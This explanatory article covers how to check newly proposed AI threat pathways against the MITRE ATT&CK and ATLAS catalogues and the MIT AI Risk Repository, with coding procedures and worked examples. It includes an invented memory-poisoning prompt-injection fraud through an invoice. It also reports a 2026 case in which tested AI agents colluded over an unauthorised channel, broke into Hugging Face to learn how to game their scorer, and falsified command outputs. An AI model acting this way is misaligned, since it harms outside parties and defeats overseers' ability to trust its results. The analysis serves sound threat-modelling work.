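# Checking newly proposed AI threats against existing threat catalogues

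## What the catalogues contain and what it means to check a threat against them

A threat catalogue is a published, organised list of ways people or machines can cause harm. Computer security has long had such lists for attacks on ordinary software and networks, and since 2020 researchers have drawn up others for artificial intelligence. Catalogues in use include ATT&CK and ATLAS, both from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and the AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which is separate from MITRE.

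One use of these lists is to check whether a proposed threat is already on record. A team might spend a month looking for ways AI systems could cause harm and produce forty write-ups. Some probably describe attacks that security firms met years ago under another name, while others may be missing from every list the team knows. Before spending more time on them, the team compares each write-up with the entries in a published catalogue to see which threats are already recorded.

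Each write-up describes a *pathway*, which is a route from an AI system, or from someone's misuse of one, to a harm. A pathway includes an actor, steps and an outcome. "Criminals could use AI for fraud" is not a pathway because it doesn't say what the criminals do or who is harmed. The team checks its pathways against a *baseline*, which is a catalogue or set of catalogues in a stated version.

*Coding* means assigning a pathway, or part of one, to a category by written rules. The rules matter because a pathway has several parts, and a catalogue may have a place for only some of them. For example, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has written rules for coding known software flaws against ATT&CK. Under these rules, described in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), the coder records three things for each flaw: the technique an attacker uses to exploit it, the direct impact,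 and any further impact that the direct one makes possible.

Each pathway's verdict at the end of coding is *covered* if the baseline contains all of it, *partly covered* if the baseline contains some of it, and *uncovered* if the baseline contains none of it. The *residual* consists of the pathways, and parts of pathways, that still have no category.

### ATT&CK

ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. It catalogues attacker behaviour, which MITRE describes at several levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific variant (*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, 2026). Procedures, the level below these, are the concrete acts of particular attackers.

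*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, contains an example that illustrates the levels. The procedure is an intruder running wevtutil.exe, a utility that comes with Windows, to wipe a machine's logs. Carbon Black, a security product, has a rule that looks for this act and is labeled with the ATT&CK technique Indicator Removal. In the version of ATT&CK the paper used, that technique belonged to the tactic Defense Evasion, because the intruder wipes the logs to avoid detection. But one procedure can count under several techniques, and one technique can serve several tactics, so a coder may be right to give the same act two labels.

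A behaviour must have been observed in practice to be included in ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations" when it announced an advisory council for the catalogue in February. An attack that someone has only imagined does not fit that description, even if experts find it convincing.

ATT&CK has three parts, for company networks (Enterprise), for phones (Mobile) and for industrial control systems (ICS). The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives their sizes in version 20, which carries the date 13 October 2026:

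| Part of ATT&CK | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| ICS | 12 | 78 | 26 |

Besides techniques, MITRE ATT&CK has entries on 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns, which link the general categories to particular events. ATT&CK began with conventional intrusions, but in version 20 MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the Enterprise part, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Its original focus is therefore no longer a good reason to leave it out of a baseline for AI threats.

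The categories also change between versions. Version 11, which Virkud and colleagues compared with detection rules they had collected in October 2022, had 14 Enterprise tactics and 191 techniques. In version 19, MITRE split Defense Evasion, the tactic in the wiped-logs example, according to the April 2026 edition of its *Updates*. MITRE also retires techniques and occasionally restores one. Version 20 restores the Mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11. A verdict therefore applies only to the version that the team names. Naming the version is fairly easy because, according to MITRE's *Version History*, the first part of the number goes up with each main release and the second marks small releases that mostly correct errors.

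MITRE built ATT&CK to help defenders talk about attacks in the same terms. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises analysts to map their raw data to ATT&CK techniques, and Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57 per cent of security professionals also used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. In that second use, a product "covers" a technique when it has a rule for detecting it. Virkud and colleagues found that three commercial products covered between 48 and 55 per cent of the Enterprise techniques. Newcomers can easily confuse this share of the catalogue for which a product has detection rules with "coverage" in the sense above, which is how much of a pathway the catalogue contains.

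### ATLAS

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, catalogues attacks on AI systems, as ATT&CK does for attacks on computer systems in general. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors, and took its present name in 2021. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) calls the two sets of techniques complementary. Most ATLAS tactics share their names with ATT&CK tactics, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Exfiltration. Two exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on one.

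MITRE also publishes case studies, each of which describes one attack and names the techniques used in it. The best-known kind involves financial loss, such as the attack mentioned in the fact sheet on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, which led to losses of over $77 million.

The admission rule for ATLAS is looser than for ATT&CK. MITRE accepts both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to test them. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence behind each technique (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A technique matched in ATLAS may therefore have been used against a real victim or may only have worked in a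 laboratory, so anyone who reports a match should include its grade.

Websites give different counts for ATLAS. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in version 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. The training company EC-Council gives 170 techniques, most likely because it includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84, but for version 5.1.0 of November 2025, and the list has grown fast. Two months before that version, MITRE had counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The May 2026 figure is probably out of date too, because MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

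Much of the growth comes from AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project in which companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also mention new forms that outsiders can use to propose entries. MITRE can respond quickly when a new product attracts attention. In February, after an investigation of OpenClaw, an agent tool, MITRE (2026) reported seven new techniques and linked its findings to case studies. In one of the attacks, a single planted instruction let the attacker keep sending commands to the language model.

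### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT repository collects other people's lists of AI risks, rather than attacks, and breaks those lists into individual entries. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes three components: a database of entries and two taxonomies, or schemes of categories, called the Causal Taxonomy and the Domain Taxonomy.

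An entry in the database is a category or sub-category of risk proposed in an earlier document. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Entries can be as broad as "Privacy risks" or somewhat narrower, like "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". The second of these falls within the first, so the number of different dangers must be smaller than 1,725. Each entry links to its source, with a quotation and a page number, so a coder can check what the original document said.

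Slattery and colleagues searched the literature and found 17,288 records, of which they read 91 in full. This search and early suggestions from experts yielded 43 documents. Later recommendations produced another 122 candidates, of which 31 qualified. They included only documents that offered their own classification of AI risks, and left out work on a single category of risk and work on how to carry out a risk assessment. This matters for the team with forty write-ups because a paper about one new danger, however careful, is not a classification. Its danger reaches the database only after somebody else includes it in one.

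An entry also doesn't need evidence that the harm has occurred or could occur. A risk is included because a qualifying document named it. Of the 74 documents, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 26 are preprints, 8 are conference papers and 15 are reports. Some of the documents do rest on real events. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), one of the nine documents in the latest batch analyses 499 publicly reported AI incidents, and another models pathways to catastrophe for six risks.

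The two taxonomies sort these entries. The Causal Taxonomy has three questions. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, intent is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" answer for cases that are mixed or unclear. The Domain Taxonomy sorts by the kind of harm or hazard, in seven domains:

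- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

These divide into 24 subdomains, from "Unequal performance across groups" to "Multi-agent risks". Slattery and colleagues made each scheme by revising an existing taxonomy until it covered the risks they had collected.

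It is easy to confuse the database with its categories, and a team that does so will not know what its verdicts mean. "The repository covers this pathway" can mean that one of the 1,725 entries describes something like it, or only that the pathway falls under one of 24 headings. The second claim is much weaker, since the headings are broad enough to take in almost any commonly discussed harm from AI. A pathway could also match an entry that has no category. Slattery and colleagues could place 1,506 entries, or 87 per cent, in the Domain Taxonomy and 1,480 in the Causal Taxonomy. The rest were too vague or did not meet their definition of a risk.

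The repository is meant to let people who use different words for AI risks compare what they mean. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The count of 1,725 entries comes from the March 2026 paper. The website still lists 74 frameworks, the total as of version 4 in December 2025. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents. Recording subdomain names along with their numbers avoids confusion, because the numbering differs between the paper and the website. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and scams, while the website has them the other way round.

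### Coding one pathway

This invented example gives one pathway to check against different lists. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice. A company's AI assistant, which keeps a memory between sessions and can edit the list of suppliers, reads the invoice and stores the instruction. Three weeks later a clerk asks the assistant to prepare the month's payments, and it replaces a supplier's account number with the fraudster's. The clerk, who stopped checking the assistant's work long ago, approves the payment.

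A coder who uses ATLAS will find techniques that match much of this pathway. MITRE's additions of September 2025 include "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", which fits the stored instruction, and "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered", which fits an instruction that lies dormant until some later event. "AI Agent Tool Invocation" fits the change to the list of suppliers. The clerk's habit helps the fraud succeed, but it doesn't fit an ATLAS technique because those describe what attackers do. The pathway is therefore covered if the coding rules require only the attacker's steps, but if they require every step, it is partly covered and the habit goes into the residual.

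The coder might also put the habit under User Execution, an ATLAS technique in which the attacker relies on a user to run something malicious. That would be a *forced fit*, in which the coder places a pathway, or here part of one, in the nearest category although its distinctive feature is not in the category's definition. The pathway would then be counted as "covered" instead of "partly covered", and the count would not show the problem.

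The MIT subdomains seem to cover the pathway fully. The fraud belongs under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and the clerk's habit under "Overreliance and unsafe use". But neither subdomain includes anything about an instruction that waits in an assistant's memory, which is probably the part the team thought worth writing down. The catalogues differ in *grain*, meaning how finely each divides its subject. ATLAS divides attacks finely but has no place for harm without an attacker. Nearly any threat fits somewhere in the MIT subdomains, but they are all coarse.

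### Why "uncovered" does not mean "new"

In a version of the story without the fraudster, the clerks stop checking, the assistant misreads some invoices, and the company pays the wrong amounts for a year. This pathway is uncovered in both ATT&CK and ATLAS, but only because MITRE chose to list attackers' techniques and this case has no attacker. The threat is not new, since people have written about overreliance on AI systems often enough for the MIT repository to have a subdomain for it.

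"Uncovered" means that a pathway is absent from a particular version of a particular list, and the reason may have little to do with the pathway. The OpenClaw techniques were missing from ATLAS until MITRE investigated the tool. A team that found one of them earlier would have marked it uncovered and had to change the verdict once MITRE published, although the attack had not changed. Most lists also omit some subjects that specialists discuss freely. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, in only 7 per cent of the frameworks they collected, and the welfare of AI systems in 3 per cent. A team that used one of those frameworks as its baseline would very likely find a multi-agent pathway uncovered, but would be wrong to announce it as new.

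The verdict also does not indicate whether a pathway is plausible. A pathway may be missing from ATT&CK because attackers have not tried it yet, or because it would not work. The easiest way to produce uncovered pathways is to propose absurd ones. The verdict does not indicate importance either, since an unrecorded pathway can be trivial and some of the most serious dangers are in every catalogue. An uncovered verdict is a reason to investigate further. To claim novelty, the team would have to search research papers and incident reports outside the catalogue. It would then still have to show that the steps could work and estimate how much harm would follow.

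The label "covered" can also be misleading. Virkud and colleagues looked at 37 threats for which at least two sets of detection rules had specific entries, and concluded that having a rule for a given technique does not reliably mean protection against the same real threats. A technique is a general description that can fit quite different attacks. A team that crosses a pathway off its list because the technique has an entry may lose the details that distinguish that pathway.

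Researchers disagree about how far to trust these verdicts. Some would trust a fixed list, because people who code against the same published categories can compare and check one another's results. MITRE recommends ATT&CK as a common language for much the same reason. Others distrust a fixed list and can cite *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which mapped real attacks that used AI onto ATT&CK and found patterns that conflict with the assumption that an attacker's range of techniques shows how dangerous that attacker is. Still others would code against the list first and then revise it to include what did not fit. This method is called best-fit framework synthesis, and Slattery and colleagues used it to build both of the MIT taxonomies.

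## The case for coding against a fixed catalogue

People who prefer a fixed catalogue argue that nobody can say whether a threat is already on record without first saying which record. Naming a published catalogue and its version settles that, even if the catalogue is incomplete, and lets a team show outsiders how it reached each verdict. Someone who has spent weeks on a pathway probably also hopes that it is new, and using another organisation's fixed definitions makes it harder to act on that hope.

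The most immediate benefit is that shared identifiers expose duplicates. Two members of the team may describe one attack under different names, and both write-ups will look original. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in biology, where Fanconi anemia has different identifiers in different databases. If someone merges the databases without matching the identifiers, the facts about the disease stay scattered under several headings. Forty threat write-ups make 780 possible pairs, but a team that has coded them only needs to compare the pairs that share a code. That comparison is still necessary because different attacks can have the same code.

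Common codes also let two teams compare their findings. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) announced a new edition of its guide to ATT&CK mapping, it encouraged security staff to use the framework because it "provides a common language for threat actor analysis". CISA is not wholly independent, since it prepared the new edition with a government research centre that MITRE operates, but its reason is still sound. If one team reports "log wiping" and another reports "anti-forensics", a reader can't tell whether they saw the same thing, but two reports of Indicator Removal can be counted together.

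Slattery and colleagues make a similar case for AI risks. They recommend that organisations use the 24 MIT subdomains as a checklist during design reviews, and suggest that a company can show an auditor how it deals with each relevant one. The frameworks they collected covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, so a developer working from a typical framework would miss most of them.

A checklist differs somewhat from a baseline, though. A developer with a checklist starts from each category and looks for problems in the product, while a coder starts from a pathway and looks for a matching category. The MIT subdomains are broad, which makes a match with one weak evidence but is no drawback in a checklist. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same subdomains.

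A fixed list also lets other people repeat the check. Someone who doubts a verdict can open the same version of the catalogue, read the definition and say where the coder went wrong. If the team had only written "we believe this is new", a critic would have to search the whole field to reply.

Finally, the team can use a code to find existing defences. MITRE publishes advice on detecting and preventing many of the techniques in ATT&CK, and began adding detection strategies to the Mobile part in version 19. A team that has matched a step to a technique can look up this advice before designing its own defence. It can also see which steps have no such advice, where its own work would probably help most.

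### The procedure

No single guide sets out the whole procedure for AI pathways, but a team can put together the steps below from advice on related tasks. One source is *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a mapping standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another is SSSOM, a format that Matentzoglu and colleagues designed for recording matches between scientific vocabularies.

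1. Freeze the baseline. The team writes down the name and version of each catalogue and keeps to that version until it has coded every pathway. If one coder used version 18 of ATT&CK and another used version 19, in which MITRE replaced Defense Evasion with Stealth and Defense Impairment, they could put the same act under different tactics while agreeing entirely about what the attacker did. The team should also decide how fine a match it needs. Scarfone and colleagues warn that matching at the finest level can take far more time than is practical and produce detail that nobody needs.

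2. Split the pathway into actor, steps, target and outcome. It helps to record the outcome the actor wanted separately from the harm that followed, because the two can differ and a catalogue may have a place for only one of them.

3. Search for candidate entries for each part. The coder should search for what happens in the step, since the team's own name for it may not appear in the catalogue. For ATT&CK, CISA offers a tool called Decider. According to Limmer, in *Helping Cyber Defenders "Decide" to Use MITRE ATT&CK*, it takes users through a series of questions about an attacker's activity until they arrive at a tactic, technique or sub-technique. A coder should keep several candidates at this stage, because the first plausible entry is often not the closest.

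4. Compare definitions, not titles. The MIT subdomain "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" sounds right for any break-in that involves AI. Its definition, however, is about using AI systems to develop cyber weapons and other weapons, or using weapons to cause mass harm. The title "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" can mislead in the other direction. It seems to be only about AI systems, but the definition extends to the tools that programmers use to build software and to hardware.

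5. Record the relation between the part and the entry, with a sentence explaining it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend writing down the rationale for every relation so that other experts can evaluate it. SSSOM also has fields for the author, the reviewer and the coder's confidence.

6. Note what is unmatched. Matentzoglu and colleagues point out that a missing match is ambiguous, because the coder may have considered an entry and rejected it or may never have looked at it. Two SSSOM codes help to remove the ambiguity by showing what the coder did look at. A coder who finds no suitable entry writes NoTermFound, and Mapping Commons' *Class* page for that code recommends naming the source that the coder searched. A coder who considers a particular entry and rejects it can keep it in the record with the modifier "Not", which Mapping Commons' *predicate_modifier* page defines.

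7. Have a second coder repeat the work without seeing the first coder's answers. Scarfone and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which the coder starts with a representative sample and other experts review it. They expect this to reduce the effect of one person's bias and make the coding more consistent. Repeating all of it costs more but also allows the team to measure how often its coders agree.

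8. Adjudicate the differences. The two coders discuss each disagreement, and a third person decides if they can't settle it. When an unclear rule caused the disagreement, the team should rewrite the rule and recode every pathway that it affects. It should keep the original codes too, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the coders disagreed before they talked.

The team gives each pathway a verdict of covered, partly covered or uncovered only after this. Scarfone and colleagues add that coders often find ambiguous wording, duplicates and uneven detail in the documents they compare, and should report these to help improve the next version. People who favour a fixed catalogue can therefore accept that it has gaps, leave it unchanged during the check, and report the gaps to its publisher afterwards.

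### Relation codes

Many published comparisons record only that one item relates to another. Scarfone and colleagues call this a concept crosswalk. In their example, a crosswalk might link a security standard's "Identity Governance" requirement to "Account Management" in a NIST catalogue of security controls. A reader can't tell from the link whether the two are equivalent or merely overlap, or whether one is part of the other or must come before it. Matentzoglu and colleagues describe a similar case from biology, in which a two-column file matches "limb" in one vocabulary to "limb" in another without recording that the terms apply to different species.

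A coder can make the record more informative by noting how the part of the pathway relates to the catalogue entry. The table lists five possible relations, each describing the part relative to the entry.

| Relation | Meaning | NIST code | SSSOM code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The part and the entry mean the same thing | equal | exactMatch |
| Narrower | The part is a special case of the entry | subset of | broadMatch |
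| Broader | The part contains everything in the entry and more | superset of | narrowMatch |
| Overlapping | Each contains something that the other lacks | intersects with | no exact counterpart |
| Unrelated | The part and the entry have nothing in common | no relationship | no exact counterpart |

The NIST and SSSOM names for "narrower" and "broader" look swapped because the NIST code describes the part, whereas the SSSOM code describes the entry. Matentzoglu and colleagues call the match from "Red Delicious" to "Apple" broad because "Apple" is the broader term. A team that mixes the two systems without noticing the difference will reverse the meaning of half its record.

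SSSOM also has two looser codes. A closeMatch means that two terms are similar enough to be used interchangeably in some searches, and a relatedMatch means that they are associated in some unspecified way. A coder could use relatedMatch for an overlap, but it would give the reader less information than "intersects with".

In the NIST system, the coder must also give a rationale for each relation, stating whether they compared the two items' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues show why this matters with two nearly identical sentences, one from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and one from its Privacy Framework. Both require organisations to manage identities and credentials, but one mentions "users" and the other "individuals". The sentences only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning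 if "users" and "individuals" have the same sense in the two documents. NIST recorded them as equal in its published mapping.

The choice of rationale can also change whether two threats count as equal. Guessing a password and stealing it are different methods, but both let an attacker log in to the victim's account. The two acts may be equal in function, but not in meaning. A team looking for new methods would want to compare meanings, while a team looking for new kinds of damage might prefer to compare functions.

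A simple yes/no code hides how closely a pathway matches an entry. A pathway that repeats an entry exactly gets a "yes", and so does an unusual special case of a broad entry. A catalogue with the single category "harm from AI" would cover every pathway. With relation codes, a reader can see whether a team's matches are mostly "equal" or mostly "narrower". Forced fits are most likely to be among the "narrower" matches, so the coder's sentence should say what the part adds to the entry. If that addition is the reason the pathway was worth writing down, the match does not show that the catalogue already contains the threat.

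Detailed codes also save work later. Scarfone and colleagues note that anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a crosswalk by deleting the relations, but adding them to a crosswalk means going back to the documents. A team with detailed codes could start by counting every "narrower" match as covered, then apply a stricter rule to the same record if critics found this too generous.

The NIST codes fit this task imperfectly. Scarfone and colleagues designed them for standards and guidelines, and recommend the set relations mainly when few pairs merely intersect. A newly proposed pathway may overlap several entries without being equal to any of them. The code for an overlap doesn't show which part of the pathway lies outside the entry, so most of the information has to come from the coder's written explanation.

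### A worked record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's premises over six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

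Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to attack programs and obtain "flags" as proof of success. They soon found a way to cheat, but mistakenly thought that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive for joining, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

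Broadly, the pathway is that AI agents under test attack an outside organisation to learn how the scorer works. A first coder's record might look like the one below, which uses the MIT subdomains rather than the repository's 1,725 entries.

| Part of the pathway | ATT&CK, version 20 | ATLAS, version 2026.05 | MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor: AI agents under test, acting outside their assigned task | No entry found | No entry found | Narrower: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
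| Step: the agents help one another over an unauthorised channel | No entry found | No entry found | Narrower: Multi-agent risks |
| Step: the agents exploit a weakness in the outside organisation's server | Narrower: Exploit Public-Facing Application | Narrower: Exploit Public-Facing Application | Narrower: AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Step: the agents take data | Narrower: Exfiltration (tactic only) | Narrower: Exfiltration (tactic only) | Narrower: AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
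| Target: an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets | Narrower: company networks, the subject of the Enterprise part | Overlapping: AI systems, the subject of ATLAS | Narrower: AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Intended outcome: learning how the scorer works | No entry found | No entry found | Narrower: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |

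ATT&CK covers part of the pathway. Breaking in through a weakness in an internet-facing server is an old method, and ATT&CK's definition of the technique fits whether a person or an AI system does it. The coder can match the data theft only to a tactic, because choosing a technique would require knowing how the data left the company. Who attacked, how they cooperated and what they were trying to achieve are left in the residual.

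These unmatched parts are provisional. The second coder should first search the AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques that MITRE added in version 20. An entry about a criminal who uses an AI system to plan a break-in would overlap with this pathway but not match the actor, since no criminal directed these agents. An entry about AI systems that attack on their own initiative would be a much closer match and could change the record.

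ATLAS also covers the pathway only partly, because the AI systems in the pathway are the attackers, not the victims. The coder should record the ATLAS technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" with "Not", because it describes an attacker who reaches tools through someone else's agent, and there was no such attacker here. The technique could be mistaken for a match for the actor because the agents did use tools.

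Greenblatt reports that one agent designed a malicious dataset upload, which was meant to make the server give out unrelated files. The coder should also reject the ATLAS technique "Publish Poisoned Datasets" for this upload, even though the title suggests a match, because the technique is about corrupting the data that other people use to train their models.

Every part of the pathway fits an MIT subdomain, so the verdict there is "covered". The definition of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" mentions reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. "Multi-agent risks" includes collusion between AI systems. Two coders might well disagree about another subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". Its definition includes skill at cyberattacks and lists misaligned AI systems as one possible cause of harm, but it concerns mass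 harm, which Greenblatt's account does not describe, so "overlapping" is probably the right code.

Every MIT match in the table is "narrower" rather than "equal". No subdomain describes agents that attack an outsider to pass a test, and matching the parts separately does not show how they combine. But a yes/no record would show six matches out of six, and a reader might conclude that people had already described this kind of incident. A coder who wanted stronger evidence would have to search the 1,725 entries for a closer match.

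The record also depends on how much the investigators could establish. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the extent of the security breach. The coder can therefore record that the agents took data, but should leave the size of the resulting harm open. The evidence for the motive is better, because OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This evidence calls for some caution, since agents deliberately falsified command outputs in over 7 per cent of the transcripts. But the examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

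The record is useful to the team even though the three verdicts differ. The team can leave the break-in to existing security advice and concentrate on the parts that neither MITRE catalogue contains. Another team studying a different incident could use the same rows to see at once whether the agents involved had a similar motive or only used a similar method.

### Coding real attacks against the OWASP Top 10

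The record above concerns a single incident. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) coded 52 attack case studies from ATLAS against a fixed list, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers ten priority kinds of vulnerability in software built on large language models. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The study used directed content analysis, in which coders begin with categories from an existing theory or list instead of drawing them from the material.

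They found "substantial but uneven alignment" between the OWASP list and ATLAS, with three kinds of gap. ATLAS underrepresented some OWASP categories. Some vulnerabilities were specific to one modality (a type of input or output, such as text, images or sound). The OWASP list did not cover how attackers prepare.

The two lists cover preparation differently because they have different purposes. An attacker may spend weeks gathering information about a target and testing an attack on a copy of its model. MITRE ATLAS has tactics for this work, including Reconnaissance and AI Attack Staging. OWASP lists weaknesses in applications, and an attacker may do this preparation before touching the application. ATLAS could therefore cover a pathway in which AI speeds up the preparation, while the OWASP list does not.

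Vulnerabilities specific to one modality probably have a similar explanation, because OWASP wrote this list for language model applications. One of the best-known ATLAS cases is an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system, which processes images. A coder could perhaps find an OWASP category worded loosely enough to include it, but readers would learn little from the match about how the attack worked.

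The underrepresented categories are a gap in the opposite direction, since the list has a category but the case studies offer few examples of it. A team that only checked whether each of its pathways had a category would not notice this. Scarfone and colleagues advise coders to examine pairs in both directions for much the same reason, because this sometimes reveals relations they had missed. A category with few cases may still be important. Attackers may rarely exploit that weakness, victims may not report it, or MITRE may not have written up the reports it has.

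The study is good evidence for one of the main claims made for fixed catalogues. Because Ogbanufe and Agrawal used two published frameworks, another team could code the same case studies and dispute particular results. MITRE and OWASP could also address the gaps by collecting more cases or adding categories. But every attack in the study was in ATLAS before the coding began, so the comparison could reveal what one framework contains and the other lacks, but not a threat missing from both.

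## The case that a fixed catalogue hides what is new

Coding reveals a gap in a catalogue only when some part of a pathway has no match. Critics of fixed catalogues argue that a new threat can match at every step. The coder then marks the pathway as covered, and the record omits the feature that makes it dangerous because the catalogue has no entry for that feature. A threat that matches nothing is less of a problem because it ends up in the residual, where somebody will look at it.

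In a study for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, Guru and colleagues make this argument from a year of data on people who used Claude for hacking. Every action they recorded matched an ATT&CK entry, but they still concluded that ATT&CK did not include the behaviour that sets the most dangerous attackers apart.

An attentive coder who follows the rules can still lose an attack's important feature by splitting the attack into steps, by using a catalogue that lacks the relevant dimension, or by applying definitions written for a human attacker to a case without one. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that lists make people less observant. Broad categories can also group unlike pathways together, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because ATT&CK has hundreds of specific techniques.

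### Splitting an attack into steps

The usual procedure records the attacker's steps as a set of technique codes. This leaves out the order of the steps, the time between them, and the attacker's reason for going from one to the next.

In two hypothetical break-ins, the attacker scans a network, gets in through a public web server, steals stored passwords, uses them to log in to other machines and collects files. In the first, a person attacks one company over three weeks. In the second, an AI agent attacks thirty companies in a weekend, reading what it finds at each and deciding where to go next. An analyst could assign both attacks the same five ATT&CK techniques: Active Scanning, Exploit Public-Facing Application, OS Credential Dumping, Remote Services, and Data from Local System. If the first attack is already on record, the second looks like a duplicate.

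Relation codes such as "equal" and "narrower" don't solve this, because each describes how one part of a pathway relates to one entry. All five steps could be coded "equal" in both attacks. Anything new about the second attack is in how its steps connect, and the record has no row for those connections.

The team could add a row for the sequence as a whole. The coder would probably find no matching ATT&CK technique, and the verdict would change from "covered" to "partly covered". The verdict therefore depends on whether the team counts the sequence as part of the pathway, and the team should set a rule for this before it starts coding.

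### Dimensions that the catalogue lacks

MITRE sorts attacks in ATT&CK by the attacker's goal and method, so the codes don't capture other properties, such as an attack's speed or who makes the decisions. For example, logging in to another machine through SSH, a standard tool for controlling computers remotely, is the same sub-technique whether a person or an AI agent chose the machine. Recording the order of the steps would not recover this information, because the code for each step leaves it out.

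Guru and colleagues are most concerned that ATT&CK leaves out autonomy. They say it has no identifiers for an AI system that runs an attack from start to finish, changes its plan in response to what it finds, or acts without human intervention. Coordination is another example, since the worked record of the Hugging Face attack has no ATT&CK entry for the agents' message board. Many of each agent's individual actions may have been ordinary.

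Sometimes a different catalogue has the missing dimension. The entity question in the MIT Causal Taxonomy would at least separate a human intruder from an agent acting on its own. But autonomy comes in degrees, and the question allows only three answers. If a person picks the victims and an agent does almost everything else, two careful coders could easily choose different answers.

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for autonomous behaviour that links several techniques. A cross-cutting label could apply to all the other techniques and show how the attacker combined them, whereas a new technique called "AI orchestration" would appear in the list alongside phishing and password theft, as another thing the attacker did.

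### Attacks without a human adversary

Some pathways have no human attacker, and definitions written around an attacker fit them badly. In the data file for the July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the definition of each of the 16 tactics begins with what "the adversary" is doing. For example, under Exfiltration, the adversary is trying to steal AI artifacts or other information about the AI system. The definitions don't require the adversary to be human, but a tactic is a goal, so a coder who assigns a tactic to a pathway is also claiming that somebody had that goal.

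Suppose a company tells an AI agent to free some disk space and the agent deletes the only backups. This closely resembles Data Destruction, an ATT&CK technique under the tactic Impact. ATLAS defines Impact as an adversary trying to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data, but nobody here was trying to do that. If the coder accepts the match, the record describes sabotage and omits the real cause, that the agent misjudged an instruction. If the coder rejects it, the pathway may look new even though software has deleted the wrong files for decades.

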